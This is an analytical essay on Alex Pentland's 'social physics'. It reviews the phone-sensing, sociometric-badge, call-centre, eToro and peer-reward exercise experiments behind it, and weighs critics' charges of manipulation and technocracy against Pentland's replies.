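# Criticisms of Alex "Sandy" Pentland's social physics, and his replies

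## What Pentland proposed and the experiments behind it

Alex "Sandy" Pentland is an American computer scientist who studies how people influence one another, using records of where they go, whom they meet and what they buy. He joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1986, helped build its Media Lab and directed the Human Dynamics Laboratory there. He has also co-founded more than a dozen companies. His book *Social Physics* (2014) sets out the theory for general readers. He now also works at Stanford, where the Digital Economy Lab's 2025 event page for his latest book, *Shared Wisdom*, lists him as a fellow of the university's AI institute and its faculty lead for digital society. The new book is about using AI to support human deliberation instead of replacing it.

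Pentland wants companies, cities and governments to use knowledge of social influence to change how people behave. Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar at Harvard Business School, and others argue that this program permits manipulation, because whoever holds the data can steer people without their knowledge or consent. Other critics, including the technology writer Nicholas Carr and the theorists Anna-Verena Nosthoff and Felix Maschewski, argue that it lets technical experts decide questions that citizens should settle through politics. The strength of each objection depends partly on what Pentland's methods can do.

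### From habit to tuning

Auguste Comte, the founder of sociology, wanted a "social physics" that would find the laws of society. Social scientists have since mostly given up on the idea, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review remarked in its review of Pentland's book. Pentland revived the name for a mathematical account of how ideas and habits spread between people, built from records of their behaviour. He thinks that Comte lacked data and that phones now supply it.

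Pentland's theory starts from the claim that most of what people do in a day is automatic and that they acquire their habits mainly by watching others. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, unconscious thinking, which relies on association and experience, and slow, deliberate reasoning. People use slow thinking to explore and work things out, but for the rest of the day they rely on fast thinking, which is based on what they learn from the people around them.

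In the talk *Reinventing Society in the Wake of Big Data*, Pentland (2012) called the traces of people's habits, such as phone locations and card payments, "breadcrumbs". He prefers them to anything people post about themselves, which is "edited according to the standards of the day". Because people resemble the company they keep, an analyst who sees some of a person's behaviour can infer much of the rest from that person's crowd, including, he said, whether the person is likely to repay a loan or get diabetes. He uses the term "reality mining" for collecting and modelling data from phones and sensors to find such regularities in daily behaviour.

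The models are meant to capture idea flow, the spread of ideas and behaviour through a social network by example or by story. Pentland measures two parts of it. Engagement is the share of possible person-to-person exchanges within a group that regularly take place. Exploration is how much members bring in ideas from outside. He expects engagement to predict productivity and exploration to predict creative output.

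Service-science.info's *Social Physics* includes excerpts from the book that outline the mathematics of Pentland's model. Each person has a hidden state and gives off signals that a sensor can record. A person's next state depends on the present states of the others in the network, with a separate weight for each relationship as the estimate of influence. The number of parameters grows only with the square of the number of people and states. By comparison, a table of every joint state for ten people with three possible states each would need 59,049 rows, far more than a study of one office could fill.

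A large weight shows that one person's state tends to follow another's, but it cannot by itself distinguish influence from two friends reacting to the same news. Pentland addressed the general problem in the 2012 talk, warning that very large data sets make almost any connection look statistically significant. He concluded that researchers have to test causes by experiment, outside the laboratory.

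The last step, which he calls tuning, is to change incentives or contacts in a group so that influence among its members produces a chosen behaviour. His main example is eToro, a trading site whose members can copy one another's trades. MIT News reported that his group examined 10 million transactions by 1.6 million members. Members who drew on a wide range of strategies earned a 30 percent better return than those who traded alone or copied one another in closed circles. The researchers then gave a small number of traders discount coupons for following a more varied set of people. In *How Big Data Can Transform Society for the Better* (Scientific American, 2013), Pentland wrote that profitability rose by more than 6 percent among all the traders who copied others. The book describes the same gain as a doubling, which makes sense only if he means a rise of six percentage points from a return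 of about 6 percent. A second way to tune a group is the peer incentive, a reward that goes to a person's associates when that person changes behaviour.

### A hundred phones

The early evidence that phones could reveal social life came from MIT. *Reality mining* (2005), by Nathan Eagle and his doctoral supervisor, Pentland, reported on 100 people who carried Nokia smartphones for nine months. Seventy-five were students or faculty at the Media Lab and 25 were new students at the business school next door. Software on the phones logged calls, the cell towers in range and the applications in use. Every five minutes it also logged any Bluetooth device within about ten metres, usually another person's phone or an office computer. It did not record what anyone said or wrote. The study produced about 450,000 hours of data.

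To measure how regular a person's life was, Eagle and Pentland used entropy, the standard measure of randomness in information theory:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{i} p(i)\log_2 p(i)$$

Here *p(i)* is the probability of each possible observation, such as being at home or at work at a given hour. A life that follows the same timetable every week has low entropy. A random week would score about 60. First-year undergraduates scored 47.3, and the two groups of faculty and staff scored 31.8 and 29.1. After a month of data from several subjects, a simple model could classify their time as home, work or elsewhere, typically with more than 95 percent accuracy.

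The prediction "of up to 90%" applies to a narrow task. Eagle and Pentland were forecasting whether the phone's owner would see a particular person within the hour, given the time and the owner's location, and they reached 90 percent only for "low entropy" subjects. Somebody who sits at the same desk from nine to five sees the same colleagues there every day, and an attentive officemate could probably predict that about as well. The phones made it possible to make such forecasts with little effort, for everyone at once and without a human observer.

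They also tried to infer relationships. Checked against a survey, they identified workplace colleagues, outside friends and members of a person's circle of friends with over 90 percent accuracy across some 2,000 pairs. This figure is also somewhat suspect, because among 60 of the subjects at the Media Lab only 75 of 1,770 possible pairs were friends, so a rule that declared nobody to be friends would have been right about 96 percent of the time. The raw differences in proximity are more persuasive. Friends spent an average of 72 minutes a day near each other, against 9.5 for other pairs, and 7.3 minutes on Saturday nights, against 0.2.

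Eagle and Pentland noted that people at a university are not typical of society, that the subjects had consented, and that others could put the ability to predict movements to "less savory uses". Among about 40 senior students, reports of how often they interacted matched the Bluetooth logs well (a correlation of 0.78), but for the incoming students there was no significant match. A reviewer of Pentland's later book wondered, in *A New Social Science* (Issues in Science and Technology), whether his models would need adjusting for age, race and class. The study cannot settle that, because its hundred subjects came from two neighbouring buildings. It also did not test tuning, because the researchers only observed the subjects.

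### The coffee breaks

Pentland's laboratory built the sociometric badge, a sensor that employees wear at work. It records location, movement, tone of voice and who talks with whom, but not their words. In *The New Science of Building Great Teams*, a Harvard Business Review article for managers, Pentland (2012) reported seven years of use of the badges in 21 organisations, by about 2,500 people. He concluded that patterns of communication matter as much to a team's success as intelligence, personality, skill and the content of its discussions combined.

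The study Pentland cites most readily took place at a Bank of America call centre. The fullest account is *Understanding the Link Between Changes in Social Support and Changes in Outcomes* (Waber, 2011), the doctoral thesis of his student Ben Waber. Four teams of about 20 people wore badges for six weeks. The bank had staggered their 15-minute breaks, as call centres usually do, so teammates were rarely free together. Waber compared the badge data with average handling time, the average length of a call, which the bank's software logged. Handling time largely determines what a call centre costs to run.

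Employees whose contacts also talked with one another handled calls faster. Network researchers call this property constraint, and its correlation with handling time was −0.61. Together with stress and gender, constraint accounted for about half of the variation in handling time among 68 employees. The association is strong for an office study, but the causation could run the other way, since people who finish their calls quickly may have more time to chat.

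The researchers then had two of the four teams take their breaks together, waited three months and collected badge data again. Constraint had risen by an average of 0.19 from a starting mean of 1.07, a statistically significant change, so the shared breaks did seem to make people more closely connected. Waber could not say whether calls got shorter, because the bank had not yet released the performance data for the second phase. Its managers were confident that performance had improved, planned to change the breaks at all their call centres, and forecast a gain of $15 million a year. Waber wrote that the researchers "were not able to validate that estimate."

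The $15 million was therefore the bank's own projection. In his 2012 article, Pentland also calls it a forecast, but he adds a result that Waber did not have: handling time fell by 8 percent overall and by more than 20 percent in the weaker teams. The bank may have simply scaled up the 8 percent. Waber valued a 5 percent cut at this one centre at roughly $1 million, so an 8 percent cut would be worth about $1.6 million there, or $16 million across the bank's ten centres. A year later, in Scientific American, Pentland presented the forecast as an outcome, writing that the single change "resulted in a productivity increase of $15 million a year". In his 2014 book, he again called it a forecast.

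The 8 percent figure is the better one, but it also has problems. "Overall" could refer to the trial teams or to the whole centre, which employed more than 3,000 people. Only two teams were on the new schedule, so one good supervisor or a quiet season could explain a fair part of the change. The trial gives decent evidence that a manager can change who talks to whom by moving a coffee break, but weaker evidence that doing so improves performance.

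### From the office to the state

Pentland describes both companies and cities as "idea machines" that gather ideas and spread them through contact between people, so in his view both should respond to the same adjustments. In the passages on service-science.info, he reports that a model of idea flow along social ties predicts a city's economic output per square mile. He uses the theory to derive an ideal town size of up to roughly 100,000 people, and he suggests laying out public transport so that residents explore more of their city. He also writes of using the equations to "tune" cities for better performance.

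Pentland extends this idea to a data-driven society, whose institutions are designed and adjusted using continuous behavioural data. He thinks the older concepts of politics and economics are too coarse for this. In 2012 he said that Adam Smith, writing about markets, and Karl Marx, writing about classes, were both working with averages, while crashes and revolutions grow out of millions of small transactions between individuals. He argued that governments able to see those transactions could track influenza from person to person and stop it, cut cities' energy use, and keep financial systems from collapsing. Pentland's Brookings commentary *Social Physics for Better Life* describes one example, a 2013 project in which 90 research organisations analysed the call and movement patterns of a whole country's citizens. He also helped start a "living lab" in the Italian city of Trento, where residents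 share data and researchers try out ideas in daily life. All of this presupposes what he calls a New Deal on Data, which would give people rights over the records about them.

The evidence is weaker at larger scales. At the bank, the researchers made a change and measured again. For cities, Pentland relies mostly on correlations. Places where people have more chances to meet are richer, but rich places also attract people and build the trains that bring them together. The living labs are supposed to fill this gap. Pentland told MIT News in 2014 that the field was not yet where economics is, and that getting there would take another 100 years.

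Pentland also concedes a limit that more data would not remove. In a passage from *Social Physics* that Carr quotes in Rough Type's *Big data and the limits of social engineering*, he writes that the theory is "inherently probabilistic, with an irreducible kernel of uncertainty", because it does not try to capture what goes on inside people's heads. Since the models leave out conscious thought, they should do best on commuting, shopping and lunch, and worst when people stop and reason about what to do. Yet in the 2012 talk Pentland said that patterns of interaction can reveal how people are going to vote and how they will react to a change in regulation, and that somebody could use this to build "the real evil empire".

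## The charge that social physics manipulates people

Persuasion gives a person reasons and leaves the decision to them. An incentive changes the rewards or penalties for a choice, usually openly. A nudge changes the setting of a choice, for instance by making one option the default, but leaves the options and incentives largely unchanged. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but on most accounts it bypasses a person's judgment by hiding something or exploiting a weakness. These categories overlap. A cash prize, for example, is an incentive that can also exploit a gambler's habit. Whether Pentland's tuning is manipulative therefore depends on what the people involved know and whose aims they serve.

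### Zuboff's case

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2019) treats Pentland as the theorist of a new kind of power. Surveillance capitalism is her term for an economy that uses human experience as raw material for predicting behaviour and sells the predictions. Her main example is Google, which, in a *New Left Review* critic's summary of her account, first used search records to improve its search engine and then, after the dot-com crash, to target advertisements. Zuboff thinks such firms eventually move from predicting behaviour to shaping it, because people are easier to predict when somebody is steering them.

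She calls the resulting power instrumentarian. Companies use it to monitor and modify behaviour through digital devices, without force. Totalitarian rulers used violence to control people's inner lives, whereas a company with instrumentarian power does not care what people believe as long as they click and buy as predicted.

Pentland's examples are mostly about health, productivity and city life, so it isn't obvious that he belongs in this story. The philosopher Mathias Risse (2023), in *On Surveillance Capitalism, Instrumentarian Power, and Social Physics*, describes social physics in terms of the benefits that big data could bring. Zuboff makes the connection through B. F. Skinner, the Harvard behaviourist she studied with. Skinner held that a science of behaviour should study only observable behaviour and the surroundings that cause it. He thought that what we call freedom was ignorance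 of those causes, and that it would shrink as measurement improved, much as the weather had become less mysterious. In 1971 he called for "a technology of behavior" as powerful as those of physics and biology, but he lacked the instruments to build one.

Zuboff claims in chapter 15 that Pentland "completes" Skinner. In her account, phones and badges are the instruments Skinner lacked, and peer influence is the means of changing behaviour. She writes that *Social Physics* brings Skinner's social vision into the present century, in passages from her book reproduced in the blog post *Behavioral Modification Theorists* (2019). She also treats Facebook's "contagion" experiments as examples of tuning. In those experiments, the company altered what users saw to study how moods and behaviour spread.

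The comparison is fair about method. Pentland prefers records of behaviour to what people say about themselves, and he wants to run experiments in ordinary life. It is less fair about the theory. Skinner thought that further research could close any gap in prediction, while Pentland concedes that some uncertainty will always remain. Pentland also has a place for slow, deliberate reasoning, which Skinner treated as just more behaviour. In any case, a resemblance to Skinner does not show that anyone is manipulating anyone. That takes a separate argument, which has four premises:

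1. People's behaviour is predictable, and their peers drive much of it.
2. Social physics uses this knowledge to change behaviour.
3. The influence works largely outside people's awareness.
4. Influence of this kind, when it serves aims that others have set, bypasses a person's own judgment.

Pentland would probably accept the first two. His laboratory has been open about wanting to change things. *Sensor-Based Feedback Systems in Organizational Computing*, which he co-wrote with Kim, Olguin Olguin and others, called for "radical change" in organisations and proposed sensor feedback as a way to help bring it about. The dispute is mostly about whether people are aware of the influence and whose aims it serves.

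### The comparison with nudging

Nosthoff and Maschewski reach a similar conclusion by comparing Pentland's program with nudging, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularized in government. P2P Foundation's *Alex Pentland on Datafying the Social for Frictionless Cybernetic Governance* includes a long extract from Nosthoff and Maschewski's essay. A nudge acts on an individual's choice, whereas Pentland's program acts on the relations between individuals. Nosthoff and Maschewski grant that neither directly takes away anyone's freedom to choose, but they find both hard to reconcile with freedom because, in their view, the influence is mainly subconscious.

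*We have to Coordinate the Flow* (Nosthoff and Maschewski, 2019), an essay in German, treats both approaches as part of a revival of cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Early cyberneticists imagined a state that received reports from its citizens and issued corrections. The newer models are less centralised and rely more on designing the settings in which people make decisions.

Nudging describes some kinds of tuning well. The bank in Waber's study changed the setting by moving its call-centre breaks, then relied on employees' conversations for the effect. The description fits peer incentives less well, because Thaler and Sunstein do not count a significant change in what people earn as a nudge. Yet Nosthoff and Maschewski's main illustration is a peer incentive, an experiment in which people earned money when their friends exercised.

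### The exercise experiment

The experiment took place in a housing community for couples next to an American university. Aharony, Pan and colleagues, including Pentland, had given phones to 130 adults there and were collecting more than 25 kinds of data from them, such as location, calls and movement (*The Social fMRI*, 2011). In the autumn of 2010 they invited the 123 active participants to join what they called a wellness game, and 108 accepted.

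The game paid up to $5 every three days for physical activity. The phone's motion sensor supplied the score, and the researchers compared each three-day period with the same person's previous seven days, so that a couch potato could earn as much as a runner. There were three groups:

- The 18 people in the control group saw their own progress and earned money for their own activity.
- The 45 people in the "Peer-See" group also saw the progress of two "buddies", but still earned money for their own activity.
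- The 45 people in the "Peer-Reward" group saw the same information, but each person's pay depended entirely on the activity of two buddies.

In the Peer-Reward group, if Alice had Bob and Carol as buddies, she could earn up to $2.50 for Bob's exercise and up to $2.50 for Carol's, while her own exercise earned money for two other people. Nobody had a spouse as a buddy, and no two people were each other's buddies. Within those rules, an algorithm tried to match people with their closest friends, using ratings from 0 to 7 that participants had given one another.

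Eleven people dropped out. For the remaining 97, the researchers compared activity before the game with activity in its last 20 days. The score was the average number of seconds of movement in each 15-second sample, so the gains convert into minutes:

| Group | People at the end | Score before | Score in last 20 days | Gain | Extra movement per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16 | 1.162 | 1.199 | 3% | about 4 minutes |
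| Peer-See | 40 | 1.266 | 1.336 | 6% | about 7 minutes |
| Peer-Reward | 41 | 1.216 | 1.342 | 10% | about 12 minutes |

Aharony and colleagues also calculated that the gain per dollar was about 3.5 times as large under the Peer-Reward scheme as under ordinary payment, and about 7.5 times as large where both buddies were close friends. Any increase is fairly impressive, because winter was setting in and the students' workload was rising.

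The evidence that the unusual payment caused the improvement is weaker. The two social groups ended up at nearly the same level of activity, and the difference between them in gain per dollar was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Peer-Reward did better among close friends and among strangers, but Peer-See did better when a person had one of each, which is hard to explain. The control group was also very small and was already less active than the other participants before the game began. The experiment gives some reason to think that peers help people exercise, but it leaves open how much paying those peers adds.

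Nosthoff and Maschewski describe two groups in the experiment, call the one with buddies "far more effective", and credit "mutual control and responsibility". But the pairings were deliberately not mutual. Their account also leaves out the Peer-See group, whose members saw their buddies' progress but earned no money from it. They were about as active as the people who did earn money from their buddies' progress.

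### What the volunteers knew

The volunteers knew a good deal about the study, which a university ethics board had approved, and they could decline to play the game, as 15 did. Each person in the Peer-Reward group had a page showing what they were earning from their buddies and for others. The rewards therefore appear to have been a visible incentive.

A critic could answer that people can know about a payment without noticing its effect on them. Someone may go for a walk to avoid letting a friend down, yet believe they only wanted some fresh air. Pentland's own theory makes this plausible, since he thinks people pick up most habits without deliberating. But Aharony and colleagues had not yet studied how the participants influenced one another. A participant's friends may have called to suggest a run, which is persuasion, or the participant may have felt guilty without anyone saying anything.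 The experiment therefore can't show that the influence worked outside awareness.

Influence also can't count as manipulation just because it goes unnoticed, or most friendships would be manipulative. People pick up accents, diets and opinions from their friends all the time, and pointing this out is one of the better replies to Zuboff. But ordinary friendships don't involve a third party who has a map of the network and arranges the influence for a purpose.

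Pentland's eToro experiment is a better example for the critics. Most of the traders whose returns rose had received no coupon, and they had no obvious way of knowing that researchers had given one to somebody they were copying. Making more money gave them a reason not to mind, but they hadn't consented. A peer incentive could also influence people without their consent. In the housing community, everybody whose exercise counted had joined the game, but a scheme that paid Alice when Bob exercised, without Bob's knowledge or agreement, would be using their friendship to influence him.

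### When an employer or a platform is in charge

The residents could freely turn down the game, but an employee whose manager proposes it might worry about seeming uncooperative. Colleagues would lose money whenever somebody was ill or exhausted, and they would know whom to blame. The employer could also change the target from exercise to sales calls. Ella Hafermalz, in *Book Review*, applies Zuboff's charge to workplaces. She argues that advocates of "people analytics", the use of employee data in management, want to use personal data to determine behaviour.

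A company that runs a social feed may not need to ask at all, because it can choose which friends' activity a user sees and test many versions. If close friends give the best return per dollar, the company has a reason to identify them and use them to influence the user. Facebook's contagion experiments are much closer to what Zuboff fears than anything that happened in the housing community.

This is why Zuboff draws attention to Pentland's commercial ties. He co-founded Sense Networks, which analysed phone locations, and Endor, which sells predictions of customer behaviour. The badge research led to Humanyze, whose customers are employers and whose badges are worn by their staff. According to CIO's *Startup Humanyze's 'people analytics' wants to transform your workplace*, Waber and his colleagues launched the company in 2011 with Pentland as scientific adviser. A financial interest bears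 on whose aims an influence serves, though it does not make the influence covert.

The interests of employers and workers can coincide. Another co-founder, Daniel Olguin Olguin, wrote his thesis, *Sensor-Based Organizational Design and Engineering*, under Pentland's supervision. It proposed simulating groups to find arrangements that would improve both the quality of people's jobs and the organisation's performance. A shared coffee break might do both. But the employer pays for the analysis, so it may favour the employer when those interests conflict.

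### The smaller badge

Zuboff cites a 2014 paper on the sociometric badge as evidence that Pentland's circle means to work outside people's awareness. The researchers expected smaller sensors to feel less like surveillance, which she reads as a plan to escape notice. That remark is too weak to support her conclusion. People can stop noticing a badge, as they stop noticing a wristwatch, and still know they are wearing it. The remark is also about measuring people, whereas her argument depends on the influence on them being hidden.

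Zuboff overreads Skinner in a similar way. She says he advised that observation should ideally remain outside the subject's awareness, but in the sentence she quotes, he recommends only "a minimum of interaction between subject and scientist". Scientists often want that to avoid disturbing what they are measuring. Aharony and colleagues also wanted to be unobtrusive, by which they meant not disrupting the routines of people who had signed up for their study.

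A weaker version of her worry does hold up. Humanyze's *Assessing Group Performance from Collective Behavior* confirms that the designers made the badge resemble a corporate identity card. In Engadget's *We spent two weeks wearing employee trackers* (2015), writers and editors who tried the badges complained of opaque surveillance and wondered whether the badges were on. The lack of a clear signal was deliberate. Some of the same people wanted the badge to replace their fitness trackers, so not all of them objected to being measured. The wearers knew about the sensor but not what it was picking up at any given moment, and consent given once can mean less under those conditions.

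### How much control?

Several scholars think Zuboff greatly overstates what anyone can do with behavioural data. In *Capitalism without Surveillance?*, the historian Keith Breckenridge doubts that such data will give companies control over markets and politics. He argues that she shows some companies want this control, but not that they can achieve it. He also cites her own 1988 book on computers in the workplace as evidence against her, because it described employees who gamed and sabotaged their managers' surveillance systems. A California Supreme Court justice and a Chicago law professor wrote in *Economies of Surveillance*, their Harvard Law Review review of her book, that she "often drapes genuine insight in unwarranted hyperbole".

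The critic in the New Left Review also argues that an advertising company cannot guarantee sales for every client, because consumers have limited money and each guaranteed sale leaves less for the other clients. Total control over buying is therefore impossible even in principle, and the company needs only enough accuracy to keep its clients paying.

These replies are effective against the idea of total control, and the exercise experiment supports them, since an elaborate scheme among friends produced about 12 extra minutes of movement a day. They are weaker against the charge of manipulation, because manipulation that works on only a minority of people is still manipulation. A small effect can also matter a great deal to a company with a billion users or to a candidate in a close election.

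Pentland does not appear to have answered Zuboff by name, but he warned in 2012 that somebody could use these methods to build an "evil empire", and he wants people to have rights over their own data. Those rights would help the office worker who doesn't know what a badge is recording, but they would do less for the eToro traders, because the coupons that changed their results went to other people.

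## The charge that social physics replaces politics with expert management

The charge of technocratic governance reflects a worry that technical experts will settle questions that citizens would otherwise contest politically. A city could tell its residents about every incentive it used on them and get their consent, but still give them no say in what the incentives were for. In *Let's Get Physical*, Banis, van den Berg and colleagues credit a Californian engineer, William Henry Smyth, with coining the word "technocracy" in 1919. A movement in the United States and Canada then took it up and proposed replacing politicians with engineers.

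Pentland's critics argue that his models treat existing social patterns as a fixed starting point, that he doesn't say who should choose the goals, and that citizens would take part only by supplying data and adapting. These complaints are more specific than the charge that he would replace politics with expert management. He doesn't propose that outright, and every modern state leaves to experts some matters that few people want to vote on, such as how much chlorine goes into the water.

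### Classes and peer groups

In *The Limits of Social Engineering*, his 2014 review of *Social Physics* for MIT Technology Review, Carr accepts that norms and peers may largely determine what people do, but objects that Pentland ignores where those norms and peer groups came from. People can't choose their peers freely, because their options depend on where they live, how much money they have and what they look like. Planners who tune a city using a model of today's patterns of influence will tend to preserve whatever produced those patterns. Carr thinks this will encourage us to "optimize the status quo rather than challenge it."

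Carr is objecting to a passage in which Pentland calls political and economic classes "oversimplified stereotypes of a fluid and overlapping matrix of peer groups" and prefers to define groups by the norms their members share. Pentland might mean only that "working class" is a broad category for research and that better data allow finer ones, which is hard to dispute. He might also mean that class makes little difference to people's lives. Carr attacks the second claim, and Pentland's evidence supports only the first.

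Some of that evidence appears in *Society's Nervous System* (Pentland, 2011), an essay about redesigning public systems around sensor data. Pentland describes grouping a city's residents by the places they visit. He reports that these "behavior demographics" are typically 5 to 10 times as accurate as traditional demographics at predicting such things as diabetes risk, financial risk and political views. His source is the website of Sense Networks, the company he co-founded, so the figure needs some caution. It also doesn't show what causes these outcomes. A person's choice of restaurants may predict diabetes better than income does, even if income largely determines who eats where. Pentland adds that the groups mixed surprisingly little. Carr would expect little mixing if people can't freely choose their company, although differences in taste could also produce it.

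The mathematician Cathy O'Neil sided with Carr in *No, Sandy Pentland, let’s not optimize the status quo*, a post on her blog, mathbabe. She was working from his review, not from the book. A fair amount of the post is plain disgust, but it also gives two useful examples. In the first, orchestras began to hold auditions behind a sheet, and far more women got in. O'Neil considers this a model because the organisers defined success as making good music and deliberately excluded other information. In the second, which is invented, a company trains a program to sort résumés using its own records, in which women programmers often left after six months and never got promoted. The program scores women as bad employees, and nobody investigates why they left.

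Unlike the résumé program, social physics can change an existing pattern, as the researchers at Bank of America did when they moved the coffee breaks. But they were trying to improve performance, which the bank already wanted. The same methods could help challenge the status quo if someone with the power to use them decided to do so.

### Who chooses the plan

Pentland wants to "reinvent societies' systems within a control framework". Sensors would record what people are doing, models would predict their demands and reactions, and operators would use the predictions to control transport, energy or public health. He imagines a bus that arrives just as you reach the stop and a check-up scheduled just as you begin to get sick.

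In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff reads the essay as a design for a society in which plans replace politics. Some of its wording supports her reading. Pentland writes that one missing piece is "how to get the humans in these systems to participate in the plan". He sees no reason not to automate legal and administrative processes, and hopes to eliminate much of the "friction" of regulatory oversight. He also recognises that his proposals need "buy in" from citizens as well as governments and companies, but the conversation he arranged through the World Economic Forum was with the heads of large firms and regulators, and some non-governmental organisations.

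The remark about the plan is milder in context. It comes from a passage on incentives, where Pentland's example is a contest to find ten red balloons somewhere in the continental United States for a prize of $40,000. His team beat more than 4,000 others by encouraging people to recruit their friends as well as report balloons. Taking part was voluntary. Pentland doesn't propose to abolish elections or parliaments, and he warns against a "big brother" government that uses the data but won't let the public investigate or criticise its conclusions.

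Pentland leaves out how a society would choose its plan. A government has to pick its own goal, whereas the contest came with one. His criterion for good design is social efficiency, an idea he takes from economics, which means that what benefits an individual should also benefit society, and what harms the individual should harm society. If the match were perfect, as he says it would be in an ideal case, politics would have much less to settle. But real policies have winners and losers, and somebody has to decide how to weigh their interests. He suggests in passing that where most people are well off, we can judge a society by the condition of its poorest and most vulnerable members. Many voters and philosophers would reject that rule, and phone data could not prove them wrong.

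So Zuboff's phrase overstates what Pentland proposes, but she is right that something is missing. He sometimes writes as though political conflict were a malfunction. In Scientific American, he lists deadlocked political institutions right after traffic jams among this century's problems. Everybody in a traffic jam wants it to end, but a deadlocked parliament may accurately represent a divided country. Carr replies in MIT Technology Review that "Politics is messy because society is messy, not the other way around."

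### A shorter commute

Suppose a city has a year of anonymised phone-location records and wants to cut commuting times. Its planners could find out where traffic slows, how long people from each district spend travelling, and who would gain from a new bus route. After a trial, they could check whether journey times got shorter. These are advantages over a survey several years old. Researchers in a 2013 project on Côte d'Ivoire, described by Brookings, reported using phone records to improve transport there.

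Suppose the city can afford only one of two schemes. A new road junction would save 10,000 drivers from the inner suburbs 6 minutes each on a 30-minute journey. An express bus would save 2,000 people from a poor outer district 20 minutes each on a 75-minute journey. The junction saves 1,000 hours every morning and the bus about 670, so the junction is better if the aim is to save the most time, but the bus is better if the aim is to help the people with the worst journeys. Pentland's rule about the most vulnerable would also favour the bus. The planners can calculate the time saved from the records, but they can't determine from them which aim to adopt.

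They would also have to decide who would be worse off. The junction might send more cars past a row of houses. A good model could forecast how many, but whether the residents should put up with the noise so that others get home sooner is a political question. An engineer might well answer it sensibly. But "minimise total commuting time" looks like a technical setting, so the residents might never learn that anyone had made a choice.

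Carr's objection also applies here. Phone records cover only the journeys people make, so they wouldn't show that a woman in the outer district turned down a job because no bus would get her there by eight. A city that only speeds up recorded journeys could easily overlook her.

### Taking part by supplying data

The residents participated by carrying the phones, but Nosthoff and Maschewski think this is far too limited a form of participation. In the extract that P2P Foundation reproduces, they grant that Pentland's approach depends on participation, but argue that it neglects the shared side of social life, which nobody can construct by technical means. They draw on the philosopher Dieter Mersch, who thinks cybernetics reduces participation to equal access to a network.

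In their German essay, Nosthoff and Maschewski contrast *Teilnahme*, taking part, with *Teilhabe*, having a real share in something. They direct the contrast at two writers other than Pentland: Beth Noveck, a former Obama adviser, and Parag Khanna, a consultant who openly calls for more technocracy. One of Khanna's examples of participation is rating the cleanliness of airport toilets. They object that Pentland replaces the self-determining citizen with *homo imitans*, a creature that copies others. They also accuse all these writers of putting efficiency ahead of debate about values, including social justice.

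In the P2P Foundation's *Neocybernetic Governance and the End of Politics*, Nosthoff and Maschewski argue that a cybernetic state tries to absorb disagreement instead of making productive use of it. In *The obsolescence of politics* (2019), their example is the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who published *The Nerves of Government* in 1963. They write that Deutsch thought more intense communication made a state more democratic, whatever people were saying, and regarded the French Revolution mainly as a problem of information.

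Pentland's research shows some of this. In his 2011 essay, he reports that the pattern of communication within a company, regardless of content, typically accounts for almost half of the variation in performance. That may be a reasonable finding about offices, but in politics the content is most of what matters. A protest march and a street festival, for example, might produce much the same pattern of contacts.

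Pentland could answer that he values variety, since the eToro traders did best when they drew on many different strategies, but he values it there because it raises returns. Nosthoff and Maschewski anticipate this defence. They say that these models allow for disruption only as information that helps the system improve, not as lasting opposition to it. They are less convincing when they compare Pentland's language with the Chinese government's talk of a "harmonious society" in its plans for a social credit system, because using the same word is weak evidence of having the same program.

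The philosopher Robin James examines Pentland's use of "harmony" in It's Her Factory's *What kind of “harmony” does big-data style social physics design for?*. Pentland titles the last chapter of *Social Physics* "Design for Harmony" but never defines the term, so she infers its meaning from the rest of the book. On her reading, a society is harmonious when people's habits fit together and strengthen the larger pattern. Managers identify the healthiest pattern, decide "which patterns need to be reinforced and which need to be reduced", and offer people small incentives to follow it. Anyone who still doesn't fit, she argues, then looks abnormal, either by choice or because something is wrong with them.

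James bases much of this criticism on an analogy with acoustics, and some of it is strained, such as her comparison of city statistics with musical overtones. Pentland also defines a social norm as something "all parties agree" gives the best results, which doesn't describe a rule imposed by managers. But he does write about reinforcing and reducing patterns, and he leaves that decision to managers. Workers sometimes get better terms by striking, even though a strike disturbs a harmonious workplace.

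Nosthoff has since returned to the subject in *Kybernetik und Kritik* (2026), a 660-page history of the criticism of cybernetics. Geert Lovink, who interviewed her for the Institute of Network Cultures in June 2026, noted that the book's last part, on the internet era, discusses *Social Physics*. In her answer, Nosthoff did not mention Pentland, but argued that responding to another person is more than giving feedback and that social life is more than "mere connectivity".

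Elsewhere in the interview, Nosthoff said that we should stop treating political problems as problems of adaptation. She said that governments took up nudging after the 2008 financial crisis while ignoring its causes. In the commuting example, adaptation might mean paying residents to leave home earlier, while treating the problem politically might mean asking why the cheap housing is so far from the jobs. She wants people to design and govern digital systems democratically from the ground up, and thinks that data can help critics reveal hidden problems. These views put her closer to Pentland than her earlier essays suggest.

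### Pentland's replies

Pentland also thinks data can expose what governments would rather ignore. In DDI's *Time to take back control of our data*, an interview from the Covid-19 pandemic, he says anonymised neighbourhood data can let people "see if governments are doing the right thing". Local maps, for instance, can show that people are dying in one area and not in another. This is a good reply to Carr, because such a map gives people grounds to challenge the status quo. It also lets citizens use data as well as supply it. It does not settle who chooses the goals, since people need some idea of the right thing before they can check whether a government is doing it.

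The reply also depends on who gets to see the maps. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Sandy Pentland on Big Data and Social Democracy* (2019) reports Pentland's view that data, used properly, can keep people "free of government control". Its example is a Riyadh study that used anonymised records of people's movements and contacts to predict unemployment and give the Saudi government early warning of where it needed to provide social services. That may well have helped people without jobs, but Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, and its residents can't vote out a government that ignores the warning. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance capitalism or democracy*, asks who knows and also "Who decides who knows?" Better data did not change who made that decision in Riyadh.

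Pentland complains to DDI that after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had exploited Facebook users' data, people heard a lot about "evil surveillance" and forgot the good uses of data, such as spotting crop failures, exposing corruption and caring for deprived communities. This is a fair point against anyone who wants to stop collecting such data, but it answers none of the three objections. In 2014, Carr praised Pentland's account of how data could improve planning but still objected.

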